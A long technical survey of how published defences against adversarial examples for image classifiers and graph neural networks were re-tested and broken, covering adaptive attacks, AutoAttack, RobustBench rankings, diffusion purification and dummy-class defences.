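Saying that nearly all these papers contained adaptive attacks is generous. Three of them (the sparse Fourier transform, Max-Mahalanobis training and EMPIR) had no adaptive evaluation, and Tramèr and colleagues describe purpose-built attacks in only six of the others. The k-Winners-Take-All and diverse ensemble papers ran standard attacks on the complete defended model. That is much better than attacking an undefended one, but it does not meet Athalye and colleagues' definition of an adaptive attack.

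### k-Winners-Take-All

Neural networks usually pass each layer's output through ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed instead keeping the k largest values in the layer and setting the rest to zero.

If a layer produces 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10, and k is 2, the next layer receives 0.90, 0.51, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image swaps the middle two values, the next layer receives 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0. It applies different weights to the second and third values, so its output jumps. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer even small changes to the input almost always change the set of winners. They wanted to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than remove them. They knew BPDA had broken earlier defences of this kind, but they knew of no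 smooth approximation to their function and expected the errors of any approximation to accumulate from layer to layer.

Their strongest version kept a tenth of the values in each layer. The table compares its accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training with that of the same network using ReLU.

| Attack | ReLU | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 78.9% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 46.3% | 51.4% |
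| PGD with momentum, 20 steps | 45.9% | 50.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 43.6% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 46.8% | 70.4% |
| Examples made on another network | 71.0% | 73.4% |

Carlini-Wagner was the strongest attack on the ReLU network but left the other network with 64.4% accuracy. This large change in ranking suggests that the attack was failing. Xiao and colleagues had also given it at most 20 optimiser steps in each of five rounds of search, a tiny fraction of what Carlini and Wagner had used.

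Xiao and colleagues checked for one known sign of gradient masking, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones. For what they called the strongest black-box attack, they made adversarial examples on an independently trained copy of the network and transferred them to the defended network, which classified 67.2% of them correctly. PGD, a white-box attack, fooled the network more often, so they concluded that the sign was absent. But Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

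When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss while changing the image by up to 0.1% in a random direction. The loss stayed roughly constant for a while and then jumped to a new level, so the gradient describes only the small flat piece of the loss surface on which the image lies.

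If the loss is shaped like a staircase, its gradient can have the opposite sign to its overall slope. Suppose the loss falls at a rate of 10 as a pixel gets brighter, but also jumps up by 1 every 0.01. Over each 0.01, it falls by 0.1 and rises by 1, a net gain of 0.9, so over longer distances it rises at an average rate of 90. An attacker who wants to raise the loss should therefore brighten the pixel, but one who follows the gradient will darken it, because the gradient is −10 almost everywhere.

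Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random points at each step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained network, down from about 13%, and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. It isn't entirely clear what they averaged. In the text, they propose measuring differences in the loss, but their formula adds up gradients, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a separate re-test, describes the method as gradient averaging. Differences in the loss seem more likely, because the lesson they draw from the attack is about black-box methods.

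The ReLU network had kept 43.6% accuracy in the original tests, so the new activation function had removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally gives. This was presumably because the attack used in training could not find the network's mistakes either.

### An ensemble trained for diversity

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which gives little protection if an adversarial example made for one network also fools the rest. To address this, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three networks together to predict the right class but spread the remaining probability differently over the wrong ones. For a picture of a dog, one network might give that remaining probability to cat and frog, and another to ship and truck.

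To measure the disagreement, they remove the correct class from each network's list of probabilities, scale what remains to length one and write the results as the columns of a matrix M. The diversity is

det(MᵀM)

For two networks, the diversity is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their lists. It is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they are at right angles. If the scaled lists are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.64. Training rewards high diversity. It also includes a second term that keeps the ensemble from giving the right class a probability of 1, which would leave no probability for the other classes.

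Pang and colleagues tested the ensemble with seven attacks. With a budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. They reported the Carlini-Wagner results by the constant c instead of by the size of the change. Accuracy was 80.6% with c at 0.001, 54.9% at 0.01 and 25.6% at 0.1. With c at 0.001, the attack gives little weight to fooling the network, so the 80.6% is due more to that setting than to the ensemble's robustness.

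The fault in Pang and colleagues' evaluation was that they ran PGD for only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. The defence itself does not hide gradients. PGD starts from a random point, so a pixel that starts at the lower end of its range can only get back to its original value in ten such steps, even if every gradient points towards the upper end. This probably explains why PGD did slightly worse than the iterative fast gradient sign method, which starts from the original image. Tramèr and colleagues found that result odd.

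They had also been suspicious because the ensemble appeared to beat an adversarially trained model, by 30.4% to 27.8% at a budget of 0.02. Those figures seem to come from two different attacks. Under PGD alone, the adversarially trained model was slightly ahead, at 32.8%.

Tramèr and colleagues kept the original code and changed the settings. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, and more steps made no further difference. Three runs from different starting points brought it to 7%. For the images the model still classified correctly, they used the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. One run reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few repeats reduced it to 0%.

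The seven attacks in the original paper did not help much. Three of them (PGD, the iterative fast gradient sign method and a version with momentum) are nearly the same attack, and each ran for only ten steps. An attack that approaches the decision boundary from the other side was more useful than another variant of PGD.

### A statistical detector

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector on the observation that noise partly undoes an adversarial change. Let G(x) be the gap between the logit of the predicted class and that of some other class. The detector computes

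score = G(x) − average of G(x + noise)

and rejects the image if the score is too high for any other class. (It also rescales the score for each pair of classes.) If an ordinary cat picture has a gap of 6, and noise reduces it to 5.5, the score is 0.5.

On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 99.1% of PGD examples while rejecting 0.2% of ordinary images. On a smaller network it caught 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner examples. Roth and colleagues then tested it against an attacker who knew about the defence. They adapted Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack on the dropout detector, averaging the attack's loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. Their detector still caught 71.4% of the examples, which they compared with the 2% that the dropout detector had caught.

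The borrowed attack dealt with only half of the problem. The score can be high because noise closes the gap or because the gap was unusually large to begin with. These invented figures show how each attack gives itself away:

| Image | Gap | Average gap with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Carlini-Wagner, just across the boundary | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
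| PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 25 | 5 |

PGD examples have unusually high confidence, and minimum-norm examples lie so close to the decision boundary that noise pushes them back across it. Averaging over noise makes examples more resistant to it but still favours extreme confidence. Extreme confidence did not matter against the dropout detector, which checks only whether random versions of the model disagree.

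An attacker needs an image that is no more confident and no more fragile than an ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues got this by copying an ordinary image. They picked an unaltered picture xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z stands for all the logits. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the examples, or 10% in a version that uses ten kinds of noise. Averaging this new objective over noise brought detection down to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary images.

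Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found much the same attack a few months earlier. Their attack matched the average logits of ordinary images in the target class, both with and without noise. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, the detector caught at most 2.2% of their examples. It caught 49% to 88% of examples from the noise-averaging attack, depending on the strength of the noise. Two groups reached nearly the same result on different networks, so a programming error is unlikely to explain it.

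Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the idea by training a small network to recognise the new examples from their logits. It caught 62.7% of them. When they attacked the classifier and this detector together, it caught only 1.7%. Repeating the cycle of attack and retraining raised this to only 2.9%.

### Lessons for designing an attack

Similar corrections broke the other ten defences. Several of the original evaluations had not attacked the whole defence. The evaluation of the sparse Fourier transform defence had made adversarial examples on the bare classifier and then compressed them. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression, which was fully differentiable, in the model and ran the L0 Carlini-Wagner attack unchanged. The attack altered a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model. The evaluation of Mixup inference had averaged several finished adversarial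 examples, each made by an attack that did not work. Averaging the gradients at every step instead reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without Mixup.

An attacker who accounts for the whole defence may still be able to target just one part of it. The generative classifier adds up four terms for each class, but only one varies much between classes. PGD on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%, before any attempt to fool the defence's detector.

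The loss also has to match what counts as success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Asymmetrical adversarial training has a detector for each class, and in one version the classifier picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its inventors attacked it by raising the highest score of any wrong class. Suppose the true class, cat, scores 3 and dog scores 1. Raising both by 5 takes the attacker's objective from 1 to 6, but the classifier still picks cat. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to the highest score among the other classes. This cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

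Max-Mahalanobis training produces a classifier that chooses the class whose fixed point lies nearest to the image's features. The original evaluation used attacks based on the usual cross-entropy loss, which gave poor gradients because the logits were so far apart, as they are in a distilled network. An attack that instead moved the features directly towards a wrong class's point reduced accuracy from 24% to under 0.5%.

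Simple attacks are easier to fix when they fail. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* proposes a detector that rejects an image if noise changes the prediction too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change it. The paper's adaptive attack combined four loss terms, some of which were not differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a very confident adversarial example and searched along the straight line between it and the original image. If a point on the line was too far from the decision boundary, they moved back towards the original, and if it was too sensitive to noise, they moved away again. Most lines contained a point that passed both checks. They also found that the paper's version of PGD left out the sign of the gradient, so its steps became tiny whenever the model was confident.

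Tramèr and colleagues' broadest warning is against copying an attack that worked on an earlier defence, as had happened with The Odds are Odd. Their informal rule is that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. They ask researchers not to use their thirteen attacks as templates either, and doubt that automatic suites can replace attacks designed by hand. The lessons are not strict rules. Against EMPIR, they knowingly used a loss that did not match the defence's majority vote, and the attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%.

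### How far the evidence goes

The failure of all thirteen defences does not give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the papers to illustrate different ideas, and a random sample might have included some that held up. But they did not choose them for being easy to break. They had expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks, because its inventors seemed to have done everything right. Designers from twelve of the thirteen papers replied and confirmed the results, which is better support than most published attacks have.

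Some of the breaks were partial. The re-test shows that ME-Net's accuracy was at most 32%, not 50%, and that the asymmetrical detectors' was at most 37%. Both figures are below what ordinary adversarial training achieves, so neither defence was an advance, but both have some robustness.

A failed defence may also contain a sound idea. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the classifier inside ME-Net on its own, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, even though it had not been trained on adversarial examples. Training on images with missing pixels had apparently made it slightly robust. They also left open whether the noise detector would work with an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits for one image are much harder to match to those of another. They concluded only that the original evaluations were inadequate, not that the methods had no merit.

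### Seven defences for graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies the points of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, using the links as well as the features of each point. Attackers add or delete links. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (NeurIPS 2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defences against such attacks and sorted them by type. Before running any experiments, they chose seven to attack, usually the most cited of each type.

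All seven defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. Their own attacks lowered this area by 40% on average compared with attacks made on an undefended network and then transferred. They describe the earlier estimates as about 40% too optimistic, but a score that falls from 1 to 0.6 was two-thirds too high. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network.

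The mistakes mostly resembled those of 2017 rather than 2020, because hardly anyone in this field had tried an adaptive attack. Two of the seven defences were exceptions. One of them, Soft-Median-GDC, had originally been tested with gradient attacks applied directly to the model, and it kept some of its advantage in the re-test, though less than first reported.

SVD-GCN was also published with an attack designed to test it, but that attack missed a severe weakness. SVD-GCN replaces the table of links with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns, which filters out most of the links that ordinary attacks add. The gradients through this step are unstable, so in their attack Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it with weights that estimate how well each new link would survive the filter. On one dataset, changing 5% of the links after training reduced accuracy to 9%.

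They tested mainly on two small datasets, and some defences held up better on one than on the other. Before attacking each defence, they tuned it to make it more robust. A first working attack took about half an hour for the easiest defence, which removes links between dissimilar points, and three days for SVD-GCN.

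## AutoAttack and RobustBench, and the defences they misjudged, 2020 to 2026

Designing an attack by hand can take days, and in 2020 few researchers did it for defences other than their own, so readers had little way to tell a good new defence from a bad one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to the lack of a test that works without tuning. They found that even researchers who had tried to follow the 2019 checklist could overstate the robustness of their defences.

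Croce and Hein went back to a fixed list of attacks, the method that had worked badly in 2017. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs on the defended model and has no settings for the tester to choose. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack has four parts:

| Part | Kind of attack | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | White-box, fixed budget, untargeted | One run of 100 steps |
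| Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss | White-box, fixed budget, targeted | 100 steps for each of nine targets |
| FAB | White-box, minimum-norm, targeted | 100 steps for each of nine targets |
| Square Attack | Black-box, fixed budget, untargeted | 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 990 on ImageNet. The suite runs the attacks in order and passes on only the images that have withstood every attack so far. The final accuracy therefore counts only images that withstand all the attacks, which is the per-image worst case that the 2019 checklist recommends.

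### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size that the tester must choose. Pang and colleagues tested their diverse ensemble with steps that were too small, which made its accuracy look far too high. Croce and Hein found that the loss stops rising after a few iterations unless the steps are very small, so running PGD for longer does not make up for a badly chosen step size.

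Auto-PGD starts with a step size η of 2ε, enough to take a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other, and reduces it when progress slows. For an L-infinity budget, each step is

z = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 (z − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves three-quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous move, which keeps large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

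In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

The first two checks are 19 steps apart, and the first rule cuts the step size unless at least 15 of those steps raise the loss. After each cut, the attack returns to the best point it has found. With a budget of 8 pixel levels, the step size starts at 16 levels. If the attack halves it at each of the first four checks, it is down to 1 level after step 70.

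Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and very large fixed steps worked best on those networks. But Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy only slightly further, to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the version of PGD that most often did best. Replacing cross-entropy with their new loss lowered Auto-PGD's figure to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size.

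### A loss that ignores the size of the logits

Defensive distillation had made the logits about 100 times larger, which caused the cross-entropy gradient to round to zero. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes this problem by dividing one gap between logits by another:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, and cat is the correct class, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. If every logit is 100 times larger, the loss is still −(200 − 100)/(200 − 0) = −0.5. The factor of 100 cancels for every image, so the gradient with respect to the pixels does not change either. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between logits.

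While the model is still right, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. It is −1 when the runner-up is level with the third class and 0 when it is level with the correct class. Raising it therefore pushes one rival class up to the top. The targeted version replaces the best rival with the target class t and changes the denominator:

−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The targeted loss needs at least four classes, so it cannot test a classifier that only answers yes or no.

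Carlini and Wagner's loss, the gap between logits, also avoids the softmax, but it grows with the logits, and Croce and Hein thought that extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradient too. In their tests, attacks using this loss left some networks with up to 21% more accuracy than attacks using the DLR loss, and never left a network with more than 5% less.

### FAB and Square Attack

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) is based on DeepFool. Both treat the network as linear around the current image, estimate where the decision boundary lies and move the image there. Croce and Hein designed FAB to correct the faults they had found in DeepFool.

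FAB finds the nearest point on the estimated boundary twice, once from the current image xₖ and once from the original x. Writing P for this projection, the next image is, apart from a small overshoot,

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − α) P(xₖ) + α P(x), with α = dₖ / (dₖ + d)

where dₖ and d are the distances from the current and original images to the estimated boundary. (The attack also sets an upper limit on α.) If the current image is 0.1 from the boundary and the original is 0.9 from it, α is 0.1. FAB then stays mostly near the current image, where its linear estimate is reliable, but moves slightly towards the original. DeepFool uses only P(xₖ).

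When the predicted label changes, FAB moves 10% of the way back to the original image and continues searching for a smaller perturbation. AutoAttack counts the attack as successful if the smallest perturbation found is within the budget. The targeted version of FAB uses only the boundary between the correct class and the target class, so it does not need a gradient for every class.

The last part of AutoAttack, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses random search instead of gradients. It changes a square patch of the image at a random position, runs the model and keeps the change if it helps the attack. The changes stay roughly at the limit of the budget throughout. Gradient masking cannot affect this search because it uses only the model's scores. On ImageNet, the untargeted version needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier method.

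### The re-test of more than 50 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of these, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same image. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of the deterministic models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the one exception, AutoAttack measured 52.84%. Its designers had reported 52.81% after running a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

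The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack in the suite. Feature scattering is a form of adversarial training, and the other two new names also refer to training methods.

| Defence | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Level-set training | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
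| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

A tester who used only cross-entropy would have accepted the claim for feature scattering, which was 24 points too high. The scaling problem also affected the network with level-set training, a defence unrelated to distillation. Nearly every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work much better. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB fooled the network on no images, leaving its accuracy at 79.3%, the same as on unaltered images. Square Attack was the strongest part of AutoAttack against this defence because the staircase-shaped loss misleads any attack that follows gradients.

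None of AutoAttack's four attacks was reliable on every model. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss came closest, always within 12 points of the best attack on each model. The others trailed the best attack by as much as 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

Square Attack, a black-box attack, did at least as well as every other part of AutoAttack on all nine MNIST networks. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 90.57%. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating white-box ones as a warning sign, so even this well-tested network's gradients are partly misleading. Square Attack did not beat the white-box attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 44.04%, slightly below the 45.8% reported in their paper.

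For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because its adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can push them back across it. They measured lower accuracy than reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven. For ME-Net with adversarial training, they measured 26.3%, below the 32% that Tramèr and colleagues reached with an attack built for it. The networks may not have been identical, but the result suggests that a fixed suite of attacks can match expert work on some defences.

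### What RobustBench accepts

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned AutoAttack into a public ranking of defended models. Its L-infinity rankings allow changes of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and up to 4 levels on ImageNet. Another CIFAR-10 ranking allows L2 changes of up to 0.5. Entrants must describe their method in a public paper and supply the trained weights, and the organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They accept some entries temporarily without weights, but mark them as unverified.

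They exclude defences with any of the following:

- Gradients that are zero nearly everywhere, for example because the defence rounds pixel values.
- Random choices when the model runs.
- An optimisation loop when the model runs, as in Defense-GAN.

These exclusions roughly match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. Croce and colleagues know of no standard attack that works well across different designs of such defences, so testers need attacks built for each case, such as one using BPDA. The organisers preferred reliable figures to a complete list and promised to lift the restrictions if a suitable test appears. They accept that the restrictions bias the ranking and that randomness can give real robustness, as in randomised smoothing.

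A designer whose defence breaks these rules can still run AutoAttack privately and publish the result under the standard test's name, even though the defence doesn't meet the conditions that make the test reliable.

RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that anyone has measured. It ranks models by the second figure, so adaptive attacks can affect the ranking, and anyone can submit a stronger attack through a form on the project's website. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of k-Winners-Take-All. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced that network's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

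### The leading models in 2026

In April 2026, a network from the 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 79th of 99, with 44.04% robust accuracy. An ordinary network in the same list classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none after an attack.

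Much of the progress came from more training data. The top entry used 300 million synthetic images, and the next few networks not built on another entry used 50 million or more. Croce and colleagues had already noted that the best entries were still versions of adversarial training with extra data and other refinements.

In May 2026, the most robust ImageNet model available for download from RobustBench came from the paper *MIMIR* and had a robust accuracy of 59.68% and an ordinary accuracy of 78.62%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a robust accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images, but that network is not in the RobustBench collection. The best published result on ImageNet may therefore be well above the best one in the collection.

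*VanillaBench* (2026) criticises RobustBench for leaving out ordinary models, which makes it hard to see how much a defence reduces accuracy. This is overstated, since the CIFAR-10 ranking includes one, but a single ordinary network is a poor baseline for dozens of different architectures. *VanillaBench* finds that recent robust models have come closer to the accuracy of ordinary ones, although the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

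### Scores that later attacks corrected

AutoAttack's figures for the top 20 models in the CIFAR-10 ranking have mostly held up. Later attacks lowered 17 of them by less than half a point or not at all, though some of those models may not have faced a determined attacker. The other three figures fell by 2.2, 3.1 and 7.1 points.

Two of the three use MeanSparse, a small addition to an adversarially trained network. It removes small variations in the network's internal values around their average. If a value stays at the average while the image changes slightly, it passes no gradient back to the pixels. The corrected figures come from combining Auto-PGD with BPDA, which solves this problem. The third row uses figures from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking.

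| Original network | AutoAttack, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Best known, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, fourth place | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse appeared to improve robustness by one to two points under AutoAttack, but slightly reduced it under the stronger attack. Without the correction, MeanSparse would have led both rankings. The networks are still highly robust, but because of their adversarial training. The error matters because published improvements are often no larger than this.

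The 7.1-point correction concerns a network with a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. Its designers built it on an earlier network with a robust accuracy of 66.56%. AutoAttack measured 71.28% on the new network, but adding adversarial examples made on the earlier one, as in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 transfer test, lowered the figure to 64.20%.

### The dispute over budgets and image size

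Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the ranking is a poor guide to practical use. In their view, changes of 8 levels are so large that a simple detector catches them, and results on tiny images do not carry over to larger ones.

Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into coarse and fine patterns. A random forest, a standard classification method, then learns to tell altered images from ordinary ones. Lorenz and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and evaded the detector. The table shows the success rates on networks without adversarial training, when the detector used only the images.

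| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, shrunk to 32 by 32 | ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| PGD | 0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool stop just past the decision boundary, so their changes to inputs are tiny on an undefended network. Against DeepFool, the detector did about as well as chance. AutoAttack's fixed-budget attacks keep raising the loss and usually use the whole budget, even when a much smaller change would fool the network. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller budgets and report that AutoAttack still did worse than the other attacks.

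The point about how easy AutoAttack's images are to spot is fair, but it does not undermine the ranking. RobustBench tests whether any change within the budget fools a model, and detecting one such image does not show that the others are harmless. All the attacks in the table were made without knowledge of the detector. The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested had also looked much better against attackers who did not know about them than against those who did. The evidence on image size has the same weakness, since it shows only that the detector works better on larger images.

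*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites Lorenz and colleagues' objections and adds that nearly all ordinary models fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, which makes them hard to compare. Its main results therefore use two weaker attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD. These do separate the models, but some of the differences may only reflect how well each model resists a weak attack. A strong attack with a smaller perturbation budget would have separated them without this problem.

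The broader criticism of Lp budgets is harder to answer. Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to small Lp changes is necessary but not sufficient, and that a high rank does not make a model safe to use. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging kind for each model, the models did worse than random guessing. A model that ranks near the top for one norm may therefore have little protection against other changes.

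The case for a common benchmark rests largely on the weaknesses of earlier evaluations. DEEPSEC averaged accuracy over attacks, and another site, RobustML, relied on outsiders to submit re-tests, which they rarely did. New attacks were usually tested on the same two or three robust networks. By the time their paper appeared, Croce and colleagues had evaluated more than 120 models under the same conditions and could show which training methods worked. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as the standard tool.

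### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. In 2022 researchers began using these models to defend classifiers. The defence adds random noise to an image to mask any adversarial change, the diffusion model removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN worked the same way, but with much worse image generators. The defence does not meet RobustBench's conditions because it uses random noise.

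Talluri describes two re-tests of these purification defences, one by Kassis and colleagues, published at NeurIPS in 2025, and another called DiffHammer. Both found that the defences' robustness collapses under a correct test. Talluri's summaries need some caution, since *AUTO-ART* also states that AutoAttack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points in most cases, but it did so for only 13 of the 49 deterministic models. Still, *AUTO-ART* attributes the same conclusion about purification to two separate groups.

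The earlier evaluations had two faults. The first was inaccurate gradients. Backpropagating through a long chain of denoising steps takes a lot of computation, so testers used approximations that introduced errors. AutoAttack's white-box attacks follow whatever gradient the software supplies and cannot detect these errors.

The second fault was that they tested each altered image with too few random draws, sometimes only one. Suppose an image fools the defence in 20% of draws. A single test will count it as a failed attack four times out of five, but an attacker who can submit the same image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A defender can counter this by purifying the image many times and taking the most common answer, which would be right for this image. Kassis and colleagues broke this version too, according to Talluri. So with correct gradients, an attack can find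 images that fool the defence in most draws.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere (2024) feeds a classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Its designers pointed out that attacks on the model produced changes that looked to people like the target class. This suggested that the gradients were meaningful and that the model had learned to process images more as people do.

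*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found that the defence's random noise and its method of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. The defence had appeared to keep 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under L-infinity changes of up to 8 levels, but standard adaptive attack techniques reduced both figures to below 15%. A gradient that looks meaningful to a person may still be of little use for finding the small changes that fool a model.

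The random noise alone would have kept this defence out of the RobustBench ranking. AutoAttack's version for randomised models averages gradients over the noise, but this does not fix a gradient that the combining step has spoiled.

### Dummy classes

The most recent case is a dummy-class defence, which needs neither randomness nor masked gradients. It gives a ten-class classifier twenty outputs, pairing each real class with a dummy. During training, the network learns to label ordinary cat pictures "cat" and adversarial ones "dummy cat". When the classifier is in use, the defence treats "dummy cat" as "cat", so an attack that only moves an image from one to the other doesn't change the final prediction.

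Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, tested a leading defence of this kind on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 58.61%, and an attack designed for dummy classes reduced it to 29.52%.

AutoAttack missed the weakness because it pursued the wrong goal. Its untargeted losses try to get some other output above the correct one. Suppose an altered cat picture has scores of 3 for cat, 6 for dummy cat and 2 for dog. The gap between cat and its best rival is 3 − 6 = −3, which the loss treats as a success. But the defence still answers "cat", and dog would have to gain more than 4 points to change that. The true condition for success is

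max( z_y , z_dummy y ) < max over all other outputs of zᵢ

The network has learned to send adversarial images to the dummy, so the easiest way to increase the usual loss is to raise the dummy's score. The attack therefore pushes images towards the dummy, the only output that can't harm the defence.

The targeted parts of AutoAttack have a similar gap. If the target is dog, the targeted DLR loss compares dog only with cat, and FAB searches only for the boundary between the two, so both leave out dummy cat. Carlini and Wagner's targeted objective from 2016 would have had the right goal without any changes, because it compares the target with every other output. In 2017, it had defeated the detector with an eleventh class for the same reason.

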